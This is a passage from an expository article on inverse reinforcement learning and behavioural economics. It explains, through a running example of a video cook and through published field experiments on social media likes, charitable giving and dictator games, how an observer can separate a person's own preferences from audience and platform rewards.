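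2α = 1 for the taste test, and 2α + 3κ = 2.5 for the stunt.

Both weights are again 0.5.

This works because the taste test and the stunt bring applause and platform rewards in different proportions. Extra settings need to differ in the same way. If applause and platform rewards always grow in proportion, an observer who watches the cook on ten feeds of different sizes learns only the same combination of α and κ from each.

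Near-proportional changes are almost as bad. Suppose viewers favored the taste test over the quiet recipe by 1 point and the platform favored it by 1.4, close to the stunt's ratio of 2 to 3. The two equations would still have a unique solution, but an error of 0.1 in the taste test's log-odds would shift the estimate of α by 1.5 and that of κ by 1. In the original taste test example, the same error shifts them by only 0.05 and 0.03. Cao and colleagues similarly note that, when recovering rewards from two environments, the equations need to be well conditioned, so that small errors in the data lead to small errors in the solution.

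Days without a video can also serve as the third act. Posting nothing brings no applause and no platform reward, so when the cook moves to the feed, the log-odds against doing nothing rise by 1 for the quiet recipe and by 3.5 for the stunt. This gives α + κ = 1 and 3α + 4κ = 3.5, so both weights are again 0.5. An observer who records only what the cook films can't make this comparison.

### Recovering rewards from several environments

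The counting rule covers single choices. When today's video affects next month's audience, the observer also has to separate immediate reward from the value of future rewards. Researchers have proved several theorems about when a change of environment makes this possible.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) lets the observer choose the environments. It distinguishes representational unidentifiability, which is ambiguity that no environment could remove, such as the units of the reward, from experimental unidentifiability, which remains only because the observer has watched too few environments. The person in the model always takes the best option, without the noise of softmax choice, and gets a reward for each situation they reach.

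If the observer can create any environment, a short procedure removes all the experimental ambiguity:

- The observer groups the situations into pairs and lets the person stay in one or switch to the other. The preferred situation in each pair goes on to the next round, until only the best is left. A similar tournament finds the worst.
- For each remaining situation, the observer offers a choice between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. By repeatedly adjusting the odds, the observer finds the gamble that the person considers equally good, which gives the situation's value on a scale from 0 to 1.

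A single environment can test many situations at once, so measuring 100 situations to within 0.01 takes only about 21 environments.

An experimenter could let a cook choose between a stunt that gets a laugh and the same stunt when it gets a shrug, a choice that posting does not offer. The cook's own utility from the stunt is the same in both cases and cancels, so the difference between their values is what the laugh is worth to the cook.

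Amin and Singh consider this much control unrealistic, so they also study an observer who must choose from a fixed list of environments. Their greedy method always picks the environment guaranteed to rule out the most remaining rewards. They prove that it can rule out nearly as many rewards as the best possible plan, using more environments by only a logarithmic factor. They tested it on a simulated agent in a 100-square maze, where the experimenter could only add walls. One square had a reward of 10 and five had a reward of 1. With a single maze, even the best estimate was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. An agent that always heads for the largest reward reveals little about the smaller ones until walls make the largest one hard to reach. Similarly, a cook whose platform pays very well for stunts reveals little about their own tastes until the pay falls.

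The two-environment theorem of Cao and colleagues assumes softmax choice. How often a softmax chooser takes the worse of two options shows how much better the other one is, whereas the choices of someone who always takes the best option show only which is better. The two environments can therefore determine the reward, including its scale, up to an additive constant.

The environments may also differ only in the discount factor. The two cooks described earlier behave identically on a growing channel, though one likes stunts 1.8 points less and makes them to gain followers. If each cook knows that the next video will be the last before the channel closes, future followers are worth nothing and the discount factor is effectively zero. On a small channel, the log-odds of a stunt will then be 1.8 lower for the cook who wanted followers, and an observer who watches enough last videos can tell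 the two apart.

Cao and colleagues stated their condition in a form that is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned it into a calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The observer builds a matrix from the discount factors and the probabilities of moving between situations in the two environments, then finds its rank, the number of independent equations it contains. With n situations, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1.

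If only the discount factor differs, the observer can use a simpler matrix of the differences in how likely each act is to lead to each situation. Its rank must be n − 1. The cook's channel has two situations, small and large, so the required rank is 1. The condition holds because a stunt is more likely than a quiet recipe to make a small channel large. If both videos brought growth equally often, the rank would be 0, and even last videos would not reveal how much the cook enjoys a large following.

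These theorems assume a fixed reward and a changing environment, but in the three-part sum the audience and platform parts of the reward change between settings. An observer can still apply the theorems by treating applause as a situation. Suppose viewers either have or haven't just applauded the cook when the cook chooses the next video, and being in the applauded situation has its own value. On the feed, a stunt leads to applause more often than a quiet recipe does. Off camera, neither leads to applause. The matrix then has rank 3, as the condition requires for two situations, so the two settings determine both the cook's taste for stunts and the value of applause. Adding reach as another situation would help only if applause and reach sometimes came separately.

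Rolland and colleagues also prove that if some part of the situation changes on its own, whatever the person does, no number of environments can identify the full reward. For example, a cook can't affect when December comes, so no choice of video reveals how much the cook enjoys December. This does little harm here, because a bonus for December is the same for soup videos and stunt videos.

Knowing the form of the reward can make up for this. Rolland and colleagues simulated a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity changes for outside reasons. Two environments with different volatility gave a rank of 552, but full identification required 799. When they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, remaining capital and new investment), they recovered all three weights exactly. The audience and platform parts of a performer's reward have this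 form if the observer knows what the performer expects. The performer's own utility has it only if the observer can describe the performer's tastes with a few known features.

An observer can predict behavior in a new environment even when the reward can't be identified. The same two environments were enough to predict the firm's behavior at a much higher volatility, even without the assumption about the three quantities. Rolland and colleagues prove that such prediction is possible exactly when watching the person in the new environment would not narrow down the reward any further. An observer who only wants to know what a cook would do under one proposed pay scheme may therefore not need a full account of the cook's motives.

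### Choosing settings that reveal the weights

An observer who can influence the platform's rules can make useful changes instead of waiting for them. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a game in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds by softmax choice. The leader tries to learn the follower's reward well enough to choose the best policy. The model fits the cook's case if the audience and platform together are the leader and the cook is the follower, although the paper isn't about performers.

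They prove that watching a follower respond to one fixed policy can fail however much data the leader collects. Suppose the platform promotes either stunts or recipes each week, and the cook has to film before finding out which. The promoted kind gets 1 more point of platform reward. The cook has no private preference, and viewers like both kinds equally. One possible cook wants promotion, with κ = 0.5, and another is a contrarian who avoids whatever the platform promotes, with κ = −0.5.

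If the platform promotes stunts half of the time and recipes the other half, neither has a higher expected platform reward, so Δg is zero and κ has no effect. Both cooks then keep filming stunts 50% of the time. But a platform that wants more stunts needs to know which cook it has, because always promoting stunts leads the first cook to film them 62% of the time and the contrarian 38%. Always promoting recipes reverses these percentages.

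A platform with a different mix could tell these two cooks apart, but Bergerault and colleagues show that the problem can arise with any mix. In their two-act example, for every fixed policy there are two followers with opposite rewards who respond to it identically, so the leader can't guarantee a better than even chance of choosing a policy close to the best one. The leader also learns slowly from policies near the uninformative mix. A platform that promoted stunts 60% of the time would need about 25 times as many videos to distinguish the two cooks as one that always promoted stunts.

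Their solution is to vary the leader's policy deliberately. After a warm-up period, the algorithm estimates the follower's reward from all the responses so far, then tries the policy whose response would be most informative about what is still uncertain. Information here means Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data would distinguish nearby values of an unknown quantity.

The original cook illustrates what makes a setting informative. If the observer already knows everything except κ, the information about κ in one video is

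p(1 − p)(Δg)²,

where p is the probability of a stunt. With the current Δg of 3, this is about 2.1. Doubling Δg to 6 raises it to 3.8. Raising Δg to 20 reduces it to 0.05, because the cook would then almost always post the stunt whether κ was 0.5 or somewhat higher. The best experiment offers enough platform reward to change the cook's behavior but not so much that it becomes completely predictable.

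Bergerault and colleagues prove that the leader's loss from imperfect knowledge shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of responses, so halving the loss takes about four times as many responses. In the hardest games, no other strategy for choosing policies does better by more than logarithmic factors. In a simulation where rangers protect wildlife from poachers, the algorithm did about as well as the alternatives or better, even though some of those learned from players who had already worked out how to respond to each other.

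Performers would be harder to study than these simulated poachers. The guarantees require a warm-up that grows exponentially with the possible strength of the follower's preferences relative to noise. They also assume that the follower knows the leader's policy and responds to it without trying to influence the next one. Creators usually have to guess how a platform ranks videos, and a cook who realized that the platform was testing how little it could pay might refuse to post stunts in the hope of a better offer. The platform also can't commit its viewers to a policy, although it can change how many of them see a video or whether the cook sees their reactions.

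### Not posting as an anchor

Even when the observer can't change the setting, days without a video can serve as a reference point for identifying the cook's total rewards. In a single choice, a cook with total rewards of 0 for posting nothing, 3 for the quiet recipe and 3.5 for the stunt posts nothing on about 2% of days. The log-odds of each video against posting nothing recover the 3 and the 3.5, whereas comparing the videos only with each other would recover just the half-point difference.

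With a growing channel, the calculation takes one more step. Kang shows that, if the anchor has zero reward, the value V of being in situation s satisfies

V(s) = −log π(nothing | s) + βE[V(s′)],

where E averages over the situations that may follow a day without a video. The reward itself has dropped out of this equation, so the observer can solve it using only the policy, the discount factor and the chances of moving between situations.

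Suppose β is 0.9 and a channel stays the same size when the cook posts nothing. On a small channel, the cook posts nothing on 5% of days, a quiet recipe on 40% and a stunt on 55%. On a large channel, the cook posts nothing on 2% of days. The equation gives a value of about 30.0 for a small channel and 39.1 for a large one, so growing from small to large adds about 9.2 points. A stunt has a 0.3 chance of making a small channel large, which adds 0.9 × 0.3 × 9.2, or about 2.5 points. A quiet recipe has a 0.1 chance, which adds about 0.8.

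The log-odds relative to posting nothing are 2.4 for the stunt and 2.1 for the quiet recipe. Subtracting the value of growth leaves an immediate reward of about −0.1 for the stunt and 1.3 for the quiet recipe. This cook makes more stunts than recipes because stunts bring growth, although the recipes are more rewarding at the time.

These rewards are still totals, so the quiet recipe's 1.3 might come entirely from enjoyment of cooking, or from praise and pay that outweigh a dislike of it. The observer needs a second setting to find out which.

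Kang describes the anchor as a normalization, which fixes the level of the reward without restricting what preferences the model can represent. That is fair while the environment stays the same, but the choice of anchor matters more when growth changes. For example, if having a large channel gives the cook half a point of pleasure even on days without a video, growth is worth 14.2 points instead of 9.2, and the stunt's immediate reward falls from −0.1 to −1.4. Both sets of rewards fit the same recordings, but they would predict different numbers of stunts if the platform stopped bringing new followers to small channels.

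Van der Laan and colleagues work out which questions need an anchor. Without one, an observer can compare two policies by the cook's total reward, or predict what the cook would post if the platform banned stunts, as long as the discount factor and the chances of growth stay the same. If either changes, the answer generally depends on further assumptions about the reward. They mention that an observer may reasonably set the reward of an outside option to zero. They also allow the observer to fix the average reward of several acts, which would help if the cook had separately reported how rewarding a typical day was but no single act had an obvious value.

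### Limits from the signs of the weights

With a single public feed, the assumption that neither weight is negative gave only an upper limit on the original cook's private liking for stunts. The same assumption is more informative about a performer who resists the incentives. If another cook posts the quiet recipe 70% of the time although viewers and the platform favor the stunt, the stunt's log-odds are −0.85. This cook must therefore privately prefer the quiet recipe by at least 0.85 points, and would choose it at least 70% of the time off camera.

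Observing the cook in more settings can tighten the limit even if it doesn't identify the weights. Among friends, the original cook's log-odds are −1, which lowers the limit on how often the cook would choose stunts off camera from 62% to 27%. An observer can also add a lower limit by capping the weights. If neither weight is above 1, viewers and the platform contribute at most 5 points on the feed, and the stunt's private disadvantage is at most 4.5. The cook would then choose stunts off camera between 1% and 62% of the time. That range is too wide to be much use unless the observer has a better reason to cap the weights lower.

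These limits require less information than the subtractions because the observer only has to know which act the cook expects viewers and the platform to favor, not by how much. If viewers favor stunts and the platform favors quiet recipes, the two contributions have opposite signs, and there is no limit in either direction unless the observer also caps a weight. The limits can also mislead if the cook is wrong about which act is favored. For example, a cook who posts quiet recipes because they mistakenly believe viewers hate stunts may privately love stunts.

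A change in the platform's rewards can test the assumption about signs. If the platform pays more for stunts and the cook posts fewer of them, the cook may be a contrarian with a negative κ. But the cook may also expect viewers to think less of someone who does stunts for money, in which case the audience response has changed along with the pay.

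## What behavior off camera can add

The calculation with three settings assumed that the audience and platform parts of the reward drop to zero when the camera is off. For this to hold, the cook must have the same acts to choose from as on camera, like them as much, and find them as demanding. The cook must also believe that nobody is watching and not imagine viewers in place of the real ones.

The calculation also needs a lot of off-camera data. In the example with 100 choices per setting, about two-thirds of the variance in the estimate of α came from the off-camera choices, because the cook seldom does stunts in private and the log-odds of rare acts are hard to estimate precisely.

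### What different records remove

Several kinds of data show behavior away from the public feed, but most of them remove less of the audience than they seem to.

| Record | Audience's part of the reward | Platform's part of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded activity | Gone, if the person believes they are alone | Gone |
| Unposted drafts and outtakes | Present during filming | Present during filming |
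| Private account | Limited to approved followers | Small |
| Anonymous account | Reactions remain, but not the effect on the person's reputation | Present |

Cooking at home without a camera comes closest to the audience-free behavior the observer needs, although a family at the table is an audience too. It is also the hardest behavior to record, because an observer in the kitchen becomes part of the audience. The observer may have to rely on grocery receipts or a diary.

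Drafts are easier to collect, at least for the platform. *Self-Censorship on Facebook*, by Sauvik Das and Adam Kramer, studied 3.9 million users over 17 days and found that 71% wrote something and then held it back at the last minute. These users discarded 33% of their potential posts, according to HuffPost's *Self-Censorship on Facebook is Common, Study Finds*. Das and Kramer also found evidence that the audience people think they have is central to these decisions. A discarded draft therefore often reflects what its writer expected readers to think.

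An observer who treats discarded videos as private behavior can badly misjudge what the cook would choose off camera. Suppose the cook deletes 18 videos, of which 6 are stunts that failed and 12 are quiet recipes that looked dull on screen. A third of the deleted videos are stunts, but the cook would choose stunts only 12% of the time off camera. The cook filmed all 18 for the feed and deleted them because of how viewers would react, so neither decision shows what the cook does without viewers.

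Private and anonymous accounts change who is watching. A cook may care more about the followers they approve for a private account than about strangers. An anonymous cook has no personal reputation to protect but can still enjoy applause and build a following. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that found people often choose anonymity when they share controversial content. Anonymous posts can therefore reveal opinions that people hide from their acquaintances, but people still write these posts for readers.

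### Practical differences between home and studio

Even a cook who is truly alone may avoid stunts for reasons unrelated to viewers. On a filming day, a helper stands by with a fire blanket and a sponsor pays for the ingredients. On an ordinary evening, the cook has to clean the ceiling. Suppose these differences make a stunt one point less attractive off camera. The log-odds are then −3 instead of −2, and the cook does stunts 5% of the time. The observer, who still finds log-odds of −1 among friends, calculates

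αΔm = −1 − (−3) = 2.

Since Δm is 2, the estimate of α is 1, twice the true value. The estimate of κ is still correct because it comes from comparing friends with the public feed. The observer therefore mistakes the real cook for the crowd-pleaser from the earlier example.

The mistake affects predictions. If the platform hid all viewers' reactions but kept rewarding stunts, the real cook would film stunts 38% of the time, while the observer would predict 18%.

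In general, a practical disadvantage of c points off camera raises the estimate of α by c/Δm, so the error is largest when viewers barely distinguish between the two acts. If viewers favored stunts by only half a point, the same ceiling problem would add 2 to the estimate of α.

Sometimes an act is impossible at home, not just less convenient. If the cook has lighter fluid in the house on only a third of evenings, private stunts fall from 12% to 4% of all evenings, and the estimate of α rises to about 1.1. An observer can avoid this error by counting only the evenings when both options were available to the cook.

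That remedy fails for acts that exist only for the camera, such as greeting subscribers or tilting a plate toward the lens. A cook never does these alone, so an observer who took their absence at face value would conclude that the cook's dislike of them has no limit. It is better to estimate the weights from acts that occur both on and off camera, then subtract the audience and platform parts from the greeting's total reward on the feed. The remainder is how much the cook likes giving the greeting apart from any response. This number may mean very little for some acts, since greeting nobody is hardly the same act as greeting subscribers.

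An observer could check for practical differences by keeping the kitchen the same and changing only the chance that anyone sees the result. Suppose the cook always films with the same helper and equipment, and a lottery afterwards decides whether friends see the video or the cook erases it. If the three-part sum is right, the audience's part shrinks in proportion to the chance of being seen. The log-odds of a stunt are −1.25 when that chance is 75%, −1.5 when it is 50% and −1.75 when it is 25%, which extrapolates to −2 at zero. If the cook's ordinary evenings give −3, the difference of 1 must come from something other than the friends. This test works only if the cook trusts the lottery.

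### Hiding a choice behind chance

Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50-50 Norm*, used chance in a related way, so that onlookers could attribute selfish acts to it. They studied the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with a partner who has no say. They put 120 students into pairs with $20 to divide, and everyone in the room learned how much each dictator's partner received. With a known probability, a forced division replaced the dictator's choice, and onlookers could not tell whether a gift was forced or chosen. In one version, a forced gift was equally likely to be $1 or $19.

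When no gifts were forced, 69% of dictators in this version gave away exactly half and 3% gave $1. When the chance of a forced gift was 75%, 34% gave half and 48% gave $1. These figures count only the choices that dictators made themselves. In the other version, the low forced gift was $0, and nobody gave $1, whatever the chance of a forced gift. Dictators evidently chose $1 because it looked like bad luck.

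About half of the equal splits therefore depended on whether others could identify the choice. Although the version with $1 gifts had only 29 dictators, this is strong evidence of an audience effect because the same people chose differently as the chance of a forced gift rose, and because the popular selfish gift matched the forced one in each version.

When the chance of a forced gift was highest, 10% of dictators gave nothing, even though giving $1 would have hidden their choice. By keeping the last dollar, they showed everyone that they had chosen to be selfish, which suggests that they cared little about their image. Similar behavior by a performer would be evidence that α is small.

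The 34% who still gave half are harder to interpret. In Andreoni and Bernheim's model, a dictator's utility depends on money, on how fair others think the dictator is, and on how far the division is from equal. People differ in how much they care about fairness, but nobody would give exactly half if others already knew how much they cared, because close to an equal split they value a little more money above a little more equality. On this account, the people who gave half still did so partly for their image.

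The experiment also reduced the audience's influence without removing it. Given how often dictators chose $1 when the chance of a forced gift was 75%, an onlooker who saw a $1 gift could infer a 24% chance that the dictator had chosen it. That is much less suspicion than a dictator with no excuse would face, but a dictator who dreaded even a little suspicion might still have given half.

Experimenters are an audience too. Andreoni and Bernheim worried that dictators would want to impress them, so they made sure that nobody could link a dictator to the full set of choices. In earlier double-blind experiments that they cite, where even the researchers could not tell who gave what, people gave less and fewer of them split the money equally. Equal splits were much more common when dictators and recipients faced each other. A cook who is invited to a laboratory kitchen and promised that "nobody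 is watching" may still want to impress the researcher.

### People who choose whether to be seen

The dictators had to take part in the game, but performers decide which of their acts to record. If the cook records a fraction ρ of each kind of act, then

log-odds in the footage = true log-odds + log(ρ for stunts / ρ for quiet recipes).

Suppose the cook films at home for a personal archive, and records half of the stunts but an eighth of the quiet recipes. The last term is log 4, or about 1.4. Stunts then make up 35% of the footage but 12% of what the cook does. An observer who used this footage as the off-camera setting would estimate α at about −0.2 and conclude that the cook slightly dislikes applause. A record of what the cook did on a random sample of evenings, filmed or not, would correct this error, but more footage would not.

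People's choice to avoid being seen can be evidence of their motives. In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) used this choice to separate a wish to give from a dislike of refusing. Their fundraisers visited 7,668 households near Chicago to collect for either a well-known local children's hospital or an unfamiliar research center in another state. Some households received no warning. Others found a flyer on the doorknob the day before that gave the hour of the visit, and some of those flyers had a box to check if the household did not want to be disturbed.

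We would expect people who enjoy giving to make sure they are at home after seeing the flyer, and those who give only because refusing is unpleasant to stay away. Without a flyer, 41% of households opened the door. The flyer reduced that share by about 9%, and the flyer with the box reduced it by about 23%. With the box, the share that gave money fell by 28% for the hospital and by about 40% for the research center. All of this drop came from gifts of $10 or less. People who missed the visit could have given by mail or online, but only one household did.

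The simple flyer had almost no effect on the share of households that gave. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to two offsetting responses, with willing givers staying home and reluctant ones going out. People who opened the door were more likely to give than when there was no flyer. An observer who saw only those conversations might think the flyer had made people more generous, when it had mainly changed who answered the door.

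To measure the pressure in dollars, DellaVigna and colleagues needed to know how much effort people make to be home or to avoid being home. In a separate experiment, they asked 11,900 households to complete a survey and varied the payment from $0 to $10. More people came to the door when the payment was higher. The researchers combined these responses with a model in which giving nothing is most unpleasant, and the unpleasantness falls steadily to zero as the gift rises to $10. They estimated that giving nothing to a fundraiser at the door was as unpleasant as losing about $3.80 when the fundraiser was collecting for the hospital, and $1.40 when it was for the research center. About half of the donors would have preferred not to meet the fundraiser.

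DellaVigna and colleagues thus learned something from avoidance that gifts alone could not show. For the cook, the equivalent would be a chance to skip a week without followers noticing. A cook who eagerly takes that chance, but posts every week when an absence would show, probably posts partly to avoid disappointing people. The audience model used so far would not capture this if it assigned zero reward to not posting in both cases, since skipping a week disappoints followers only when they notice.

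Another way to measure the value of an audience is to ask people what they would pay to have one or to avoid it. *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride* (Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2022) used experiments on exercise and charitable behavior to put a monetary value on public recognition. Recognition motivated people to do more, but having others see their results significantly benefited high performers and harmed low performers. A *Replication Report* on the paper's effort experiment, which used classroom, laboratory and online samples, reproduced the results and found them robust.

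An audience can matter a lot even when its average effect is small. Suppose half of a group of cooks gain a point when others see them perform a stunt, because they do it well, and the other half lose a point because they do it badly. The average effect is zero, although every cook cares about viewers. The cooks who expect shame will tend not to post, so a study of only active performers will overestimate how much people in general enjoy being watched.

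### Imagined viewers and self-image

A person may go on performing after the last viewer leaves. Someone who has filmed for years might hear the comments while cooking alone, and choose a dish partly for how it would look. Let λ be the fraction of the real audience's influence that the imagined audience retains. The cook's off-camera log-odds become

−2 + λαΔm = −2 + λ.

If λ is 0.5, the log-odds of a stunt in private are −1.5, so the cook does stunts 18% of the time there. The observer then estimates the audience's contribution as −1 − (−1.5) = 0.5 and α as 0.25, half its true value. The same calculation applies to a cook who thinks there is a 50% chance that someone is watching.

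This error lowers the estimate of α, while practical obstacles to private stunts raise it. If the imagined audience is as strong as the real one among friends and the penalty for stunts is also one point larger at home, the log-odds are −2, and the ordinary off-camera evenings exactly match what the observer's assumptions predict. The observer therefore can't treat a plausible estimate as evidence that those assumptions hold.

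The lottery test would not reveal an imagined audience either. As the chance of being seen approaches zero, the log-odds approach −1.5 instead of −2. The cook's ordinary evenings also give −1.5, because the cook imagines viewers in both cases. Still, if the imagined audience favors stunts and the cook likes applause, the off-camera log-odds set an upper limit on the cook's private liking for stunts.

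Self-image is a different problem because it doesn't require even an imagined viewer. A cook may make stock from scratch because using a cube would feel like cheating. Under the working definition, this pride is part of the cook's own utility. If it is equally strong in every setting, it cancels when the observer estimates α. But a camera may strengthen the pride by reminding the cook of being "a serious cook". The observer would then count the increase as part of the audience's influence, though no viewer's reaction was involved.

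Pride and guilt also make private choices a less reliable guide to what would please someone. The central example in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024) is Norma, who has to divide money between herself and a friend. Norma would feel so guilty about keeping everything that she always divides it equally. Yet she would be happiest if someone else made the decision and gave her all of it. She can't show this by choosing to hand over the decision, because she would feel guilty about that choice too.

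Bernheim and colleagues give a short proof that the problem is general. Suppose a person's utility, U(X, x), depends on both the set of options X and the option x they choose from it. Adding any amount W(X) that depends only on the set raises or lowers the utility of all its options equally, so the person makes the same choices. An observer can therefore learn which option the person prefers from a given set, but not whether they would rather have faced a different set. Even unlimited records of the cook's unwatched evenings would not show how the cook feels about having to choose dinner.

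This criticism also applies to experiments that let people opt out. DellaVigna and colleagues argued that if people give to prove their generosity to themselves or others, they should be reluctant to check the opt-out box, because checking it signals an unwillingness to give. But 10 to 12% of households checked it. Bernheim and colleagues reply that people may feel bad about avoiding a request as well as about refusing it. The avoidance still shows that many households disliked the visit, but the dollar estimates depend on assuming that people feel no guilt about avoiding it. Bernheim and colleagues raise the same objection to other studies that price a situation by what people would pay to enter or leave it, including the one by Butera and colleagues.

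An online experiment tested whether choosing matters in itself by having either the participant or a computer choose how to divide money between two people. Participants expected to feel better about the same division when the computer chose it, without revealing the alternative, than when they chose it themselves. The difference was larger for unequal divisions. In some cases, a person would choose the fairer division but prefer that the computer assign the selfish one.

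Bernheim and colleagues got around the problem by asking participants what mental states they expected from each option, such as guilt or financial satisfaction, and using their choices to estimate how much each state mattered. This assumes that each state matters just as much when someone else chooses. The same approach could help with a performer, who could report how proud or embarrassed they expect to feel about an act when alone and when others are watching. Such reports would also matter for the assistant program that plans the cook's free Sunday. The program might buy vegetables because the cook always makes soup from scratch when alone, even though the cook would have been delighted if someone else had ordered pizza.

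### Private likes on X

Social media platforms sometimes remove part of an audience for millions of people at once. On June 12, 2024, X, formerly Twitter, stopped letting third parties see who had liked a post. Until then, anyone could look up a user's likes, so a user who enjoyed a post by an extremist or a pornographic performer had a reason not to click "like". If that reason held many users back, likes for such posts should have risen after the change.

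Chuai and colleagues looked for this rise in 153,704 posts from 1,045 accounts, covering the eight weeks before the change and the four weeks after it. The posts had received over 324 million likes. The researchers classified four kinds of account as risky to like in public: politicians, political influencers, people on a published list of extremists, and performers from the subscription site OnlyFans. The comparison group was actors, singers, gamers and technology influencers. The researchers measured how much more likes shifted for the risky accounts than for the comparison group. This method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, so they also compared likes on the risky accounts with reposts, which remained public.

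Likes for risky accounts did not detectably rise in either comparison. The estimates were a 1% increase relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval −2.3% to 4.4%) and a 1% decrease relative to reposts (−2.5% to 0.5%). Likes rose by 6% for extremists and 13% for left-leaning political influencers relative to the comparison group, but did not rise relative to reposts for either. A general increase in attention to those accounts would explain this pattern better than a new willingness to like them in secret.

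The result is good evidence against a large average effect, but it doesn't show that people like posts without regard to who is watching. People could still see who had liked their posts, so someone who likes a politician's post partly to get the politician's attention still has the viewer they care about most. X also kept using likes in its ranking, so a like could still change what the user saw next and how far the post spread. In the three-part reward, X reduced the audience's part but left the platform's part in place.

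Many users may also not have known that their likes had become private. Chuai and colleagues surveyed 203 American users of X, and about 46% said they first learned of the change from the survey. If only a little over half of those giving likes knew about the change, and the rest acted as if their likes were still public, the effect on those who knew could be nearly twice the average. The upper end of the first confidence interval would then correspond to a rise of about 8% among them.

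The same survey asked people to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to like posts on various topics if their likes were public and if their likes were private. Privacy raised the ratings by 3 to 5 points for topics such as abortion, immigration and transgender rights. The ratings did not change significantly for art or for charities that fight hunger, though they rose by almost 4 points for pop culture. For abortion, the average rose from about 35 to 40. If the ratings are read as probabilities, that is a change of 0.2 in the log-odds, a fifth of the cook's response to friends.

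Chuai and colleagues suggest that the survey and the platform data differ because people don't always do what they say they intend to. The survey's design may also have contributed, since each person answered for both public and private likes and could easily guess which answer the researchers expected to be higher. Both sets of results are compatible with a small true effect. A stronger test would also hide likers from the people whose posts they liked, make sure users knew this, and follow the same users before and after the change. Otherwise, averaging in users who had never worried about being seen could hide the effect on those who became bolder.

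## Field experiments that changed the audience or the platform's rewards

When X hid who had liked a post, people who react to posts lost part of their audience. Researchers have also studied how people who write posts behaved after they gained followers, approval or a different kind of pay.

An experiment like this could reveal the cook's motives without off-camera observations. On the public feed, the log-odds of a stunt are 0.5. Suppose an experimenter leads the cook to expect viewers to favor the stunt by 3 points instead of 2, and changes nothing else. If the log-odds rise to 1, α is 0.5, because the cook's own utility cancels, as in the comparison of settings. A second experiment that raises the platform's reward for stunts by a point gives κ in the same way. An observer who knows the original m and g can then subtract the audience and platform contributions from 0.5 to get −2, the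 stunt's private disadvantage.

It is hard to change the audience's response without also changing the platform rewards a performer expects. If the extra applause also leads the cook to expect another point of platform reward, the log-odds rise to 1.5, and an observer who ignores the platform will estimate α at 1. Random assignment does not prevent this mistake, because it shows that the experiment caused the change in behavior but not which motive was responsible. Most experiments on posting also measure how often people post rather than what they post, so they reveal the reward of posting relative to not posting.

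### New followers on Twitter

Toubia and Stephen, in *Intrinsic versus Image-Related Motivations in Social Media*, tracked 2,493 Twitter users who had no apparent financial reason to post, from September 2009 to February 2010. The researchers picked 100 at random from the 1,355 who were active and gave each of them up to 100 new followers over 50 days, using fake accounts with names, photographs and regular tweets. By the end, the median user in this group had 85 more followers than the median user in the comparison group.

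Toubia and Stephen expected a growing audience to make people post more if they post because they enjoy broadcasting ("intrinsic motivation"), and less if they post to gain status. They expected the decrease because posting is a way to attract followers, and each new follower adds less status than the last.

Overall, 41% of the users with new followers posted more often afterwards than before, compared with 34% of the others. A difference of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). The results varied with how many followers people had at the start:

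| Followers at the start | Posted more: new followers | Posted more: comparison | Posted less: new followers | Posted less: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | 29% | 21% | 24% | 19% |
| 13–26 | 63% | 35% | 16% | 37% |
| 27–61 | 56% | 37% | 28% | 43% |
| 62–245 | 20% | 45% | 70% | 47% |
| 246 or more | 40% | 38% | 50% | 57% |

New followers seem to have encouraged people who started with 13 to 26 followers and discouraged those who started with 62 to 245. Toubia and Stephen conclude that people with small audiences are motivated mainly by enjoyment of broadcasting, and people with larger ones mainly by status. The pattern is plausible but needs a larger experiment to confirm it, because each row includes only about 20 people who received followers, and the smallest p-value, about 0.016, would not be significant after a standard correction for ten comparisons.

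People with 62 to 245 followers might also have posted less because they felt uncomfortable in front of strangers. Toubia and Stephen think this is unlikely, since these users already averaged about 150 followers before the new ones arrived. But adding 100 strangers would enlarge that audience by about two-thirds, so discomfort remains possible.

### A model that divides pleasure from status

To measure the two motives, Toubia and Stephen fitted a model of what each user with new followers did every day. The utility of a day with s followers is

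θ₁(1 + s)^θ₂ + pθ₃(1 + s)^θ₄ + θ₅n + θ₆p,

where p is 1 if the user posts that day and 0 otherwise, and n is 1 if the user follows someone new. The first term is the status that comes from having followers, which the user enjoys whether or not they post. The second is the intrinsic pleasure of posting. The last two are the costs of following someone and of posting. Users in the model plan ahead and know how each action tends to change their follower count. On average, users gained about 0.2 followers on days when they only posted, and 0.02 on days when they neither posted nor followed anyone.

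The average estimates were 0.31 for θ₁, 0.33 for θ₂, 0.69 for θ₃, 0.27 for θ₄ and −5.1 for θ₆. With these values, a user with 100 followers gets 1.4 points of status every day and 2.3 points of pleasure on days with a post. Users posted on about a quarter of days, so over time status adds up to more than pleasure. Toubia and Stephen calculated that intrinsic pleasure made up 25% of the combined total for the average user and 13% for the median user. The published version, *Intrinsic vs. Image-Related Utility in Social Media* (2013), also concludes that image-related utility is larger for most users.

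This split depends on the assumed shapes of the terms. The "intrinsic" pleasure of posting grows with the audience, so for the user with 100 followers it would drop from 2.3 points to 0.7 if they all left. Under the working definition of own utility, about 70% of it therefore belongs to the audience's part of the reward. The remaining 0.7 may not be pleasure, because the user would make all the same choices if we subtracted 0.7 points from both the pleasure and the disutility of posting at every follower count.

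The total amount of status is just as uncertain. If the same user got one more point of status every day, whatever they did, none of their choices would change, but the intrinsic share of their utility would fall from 29% to 19%.

Potential shaping also allows a love of having followers to replace a liking for the acts that attract them without changing behavior, as in the example of the growing channel. Adding followers at random does not show which explanation is right, because both predict the same posting at every follower count. Toubia and Stephen's model can distinguish them only because it assumes that pleasure and status follow particular curves.

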